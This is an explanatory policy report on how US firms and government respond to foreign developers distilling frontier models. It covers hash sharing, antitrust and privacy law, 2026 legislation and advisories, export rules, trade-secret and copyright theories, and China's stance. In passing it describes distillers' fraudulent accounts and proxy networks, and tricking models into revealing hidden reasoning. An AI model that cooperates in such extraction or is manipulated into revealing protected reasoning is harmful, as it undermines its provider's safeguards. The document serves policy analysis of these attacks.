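CNAS recommends that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashes (fingerprints) of prompts. Hashes let two companies discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

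Prompts are harder to match than copies of a video. Changing the numbers in "What is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462?" completely changes its hash. The companies would have to remove the numbers before hashing, or hash short runs of words and count the matches. Hashing also doesn't fully protect privacy, since anyone who can guess a prompt can compute its hash and check whether it is on the list.

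The main industry channel for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its public brief describes distillers' methods in general terms and aims to help developers agree on "shared norms around responsible model use". The three companies began exchanging information about actual distillation attempts in April. However, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from that month that they were sharing little because they were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. In June, CNAS noted that xAI was not a member of the Forum and proposed that aggregators also join to share such information.

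Antitrust law is relevant because competitors who discuss their customers could agree on prices, or on whom to refuse. Just Security expects courts to allow a narrow exchange of security information, but companies would have to analyse each case, and cautious lawyers will slow them down. The rules for ordinary cybersecurity are clearer. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law added an exemption. Distillation does not fit these rules neatly, because a distiller abuses a service that the provider sells and need not break into a network or use malware.

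The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, restricts when providers may disclose customers' communications and records. One exception allows disclosures that protect the provider's own "rights or property", but CNAS considers it unsettled whether this permits routine sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may exchange indicators that don't reveal what customers wrote.

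Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly flags a university's benchmark runs and the others act on its list, the university loses access to every leading model at once. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence, such as a template or a hashed card number, and each deciding for themselves how to act. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) favours sharing threat intelligence partly because it also helps against hacking, fraud and other misuse. Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warned that measures aimed only at distillation could draw resources away from countering other threats, such as the theft of model weights.

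### What governments have done

Most of the US measures of 2026 consist of promises, advice or proposals:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | A House committee approves the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | None until Congress passes it |
| April 23 | White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Commits the administration to help companies, and places no duties on them |
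| June | National security memorandum NSPM-11 | Directs military and intelligence agencies |
| September 8 | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Recommendations only |
| October 22 | Two House members introduce the AI Cyber Defense Act | None until Congress passes it |
| November 19 | Commerce Department export rule | Binding, but covers chips and data centres |

NSTM-4 came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists its four commitments:

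- share information with American AI companies about distillers' tactics and identities
- help the companies coordinate with each other
- develop best practices with them for detecting and stopping campaigns
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable

The last of these is the vaguest. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from a Washington think tank, objects that the memorandum names no legal authority for punishing anyone and sets out no plan for enforcement. The memorandum does recognise that distillation has legitimate uses, including in developing open models.

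In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and protect leading models from foreign theft (The Next Web, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*).

The September advisory recommends that AI companies take three actions. First, they should detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. Second, they should subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, although this can harm honest customers. Third, they should correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. The advice is not binding, and companies that follow the third recommendation must still work out for themselves what antitrust and privacy law permit.

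H.R. 8283 would go further by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted American models' capabilities and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of them, set up a channel for providers to share information voluntarily and confidentially, and issue best practices. Officials would then vote on adding each company to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. The president could also freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government in mid-November to pass the bill and sanction the companies involved.

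The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have the US standards institute NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would be useful because providers currently decide for themselves what counts as an attack.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". By mid-October, the government had listed nobody over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing might not achieve much on its own. The Commerce Department does not treat a hosted model's answers as controlled exports, so CNAS warns that an American provider might still be allowed to serve a listed company. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since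 January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in the summer of 2026.

### The export rule and Chinese release dates

The November rule is binding, but it restricts the computing power a distiller trains on, not the answers it collects. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know, or should know, that it will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Some data centres that already serve such companies must get permission by February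 17, 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that providers' safeguards are already slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This claim comes from one anonymous person, and the model is also about four times the size of its predecessor, which alone could cause delays. Zhipu was still making progress, releasing GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model, in the same week. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that protection against distillation should take effect sooner than limits on computing power, because it hampers the fine-tuning behind intermediate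 releases. Limits on computing power matter more for training the next generation from scratch.

### What terms of use can reach

OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and SpaceXAI all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, according to Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*. A distiller who accepted those terms and trained a rival model on the outputs has probably broken a contract. The provider can close the account without going to court. It can also sue for damages, but it would have to prove what the copying cost it.

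A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a company buys saved conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime did, it may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider would have a claim against the vendor or the original user, who may be hard to find and unable to pay.

Breaking a contract is not a crime. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if every violation of a company's terms counted as theft, the concept of theft would have no limits. Using a false identity is more serious because it may support a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which does not generally cover ordinary violations of terms. CNAS adds that using false credentials may amount to wire fraud. These laws therefore fit the proxy networks and fraudulent accounts better than they fit distillation itself.

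### Whether purchased answers can reveal a trade secret

Under US law, a trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Taking it by "improper means" is illegal, but working it out by examining a lawfully bought product is allowed. The question is whether a distiller who infers a model's skills from purchased answers is lawfully examining a product in this sense.

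Legal Layer argues that it is not. An API customer never owns the model and has only a conditional right to use its outputs, and the legal definition of improper means includes electronic espionage, which could cover fake accounts and concealed routing. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a related theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned and the provider protects it by controlling access.

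LawAI, however, considers such a claim very unlikely to succeed under current law. The Center for Data Innovation points out that outputs are not trade secrets, and that a provider would struggle to prove which of a student model's abilities came from those outputs. A provider without access to the student's training records would face the same problem that outside researchers faced with Kimi K3.

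The closest precedent is probably *Compulife v. Newman*. In that case, a US appeals court held in 2020 that a competitor who used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes could have misappropriated the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. This helps providers because it suggests that volume and method matter. But those quotes came from a database, while a language model writes new text, and a student model trained on that text ends up with different weights. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* notes this difference and mentions a more recent suit over jailbreaking, which the parties settled before a court could decide the issue.

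A provider may have a stronger legal case against a distiller who copies hidden reasoning than against one who copies ordinary answers. The provider keeps the reasoning encrypted, so a distiller who tricks the model into revealing it can hardly claim to have lawfully bought it. No court seems to have ruled on this.

### Copyright and enforcement abroad

Copyright offers providers even less. According to the Congressional Research Service, US courts have not recognised copyright in works without a human author. A person who edits or arranges a model's text may own some rights in the result, but that person is usually the customer. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also gives customers ownership of the outputs, so OpenAI might have no copyright to assert even if one existed. The student model also need not contain a copy of the teacher model, and Hulse, Newby and colleagues point out in *DeepSeek, Model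 Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that it may have a completely different architecture.

A provider that won in an American court would still have to collect from a company whose staff and assets may be mostly in China. Criminal charges would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Defendants can also be scattered across several countries. In 2024, Microsoft sued a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and according to CNAS, the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

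### China's defence of distillation

China's Ministry of Commerce calls distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and accuses Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, July 2026; *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, September 2026). The ministry is right about the method, and American companies do train on Chinese models' outputs. But Chinese developers publish many of those models for others to use, so an American company that follows the licence has permission.

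The ministry also objects to "unfair terms" in user agreements, such as broad geographic restrictions. The complaint is fair for a Chinese programmer who wants help with code and cannot buy Claude legally, but it is a weaker defence of distillers, because the ban on training competing models also applies to customers in countries where Claude is sold.

The ministry says China will "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to contain Chinese AI companies, but it has not said which ones. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026), which supports sanctions, considers limits on exports of critical minerals the most serious possibility, because the United States has little capacity to process heavy rare earths. It therefore recommends that the United States escalate its penalties in stages, with clear conditions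 for lifting each one.

Chinese officials have been more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to the Reuters investigation published by the Khaleej Times. The officials made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection, so at least some of them think the difference matters.

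### Providers' own training data

American developers trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case over its use of pirated books, for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

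Just Security replies that authors can sue American developers in American courts, while distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and are largely beyond those courts' reach. It adds that the government has an interest in keeping advanced capabilities from China's military whether or not the providers behaved well. That security interest justifies government action, but it doesn't answer the charge that the providers object to something they did themselves.

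The Bartz case suggests a more consistent position. The judge found that training on books could be fair use, and the company's liability came from how it had obtained them. By the same reasoning, the strongest complaint against distillers is that they used false identities and concealed their access, not that their models learned from someone else's work. A provider that takes this view would have a weaker complaint against a rival that trained on answers people had posted openly.

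### Protection for incumbents

Rules against copying can also protect the companies that are already ahead. The terms of use forbid customers from using the best models to build competitors, and the companies that would share lists of suspicious accounts are the market leaders. American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* warns that broad restrictions on distillation could slow innovation and hurt American developers, because so many rely on it.

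Supporters of new rules reply that they want narrow ones. CNAS limits its definition of adversarial distillation to unauthorised access on behalf of foreign adversaries and companies under their control, and H.R. 8283 also targets foreign companies. An American start-up that broke OpenAI's terms would face a contract dispute, not sanctions. Other proposals are broader. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended that Congress criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service. A provider could then change which of its competitors' training methods were crimes by rewriting its terms.

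Established developers can also respond commercially, without any new law. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to study a large developer whose rival distils its product and sells the copy for less. The developer can distil its own model and offer a cheap version itself, which drives the rival out of the market under some conditions. The rival may distil less if it expects this response. Customers would get cheaper models at first but might end up with only one seller.

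Toner was also concerned that companies could cite protecting their intellectual property as a reason to withhold information about risks. She listed what governments and the public most need to know, including the results of safety tests and how far AI has automated AI research, and found that this information overlaps little with the secrets a competitor would want.
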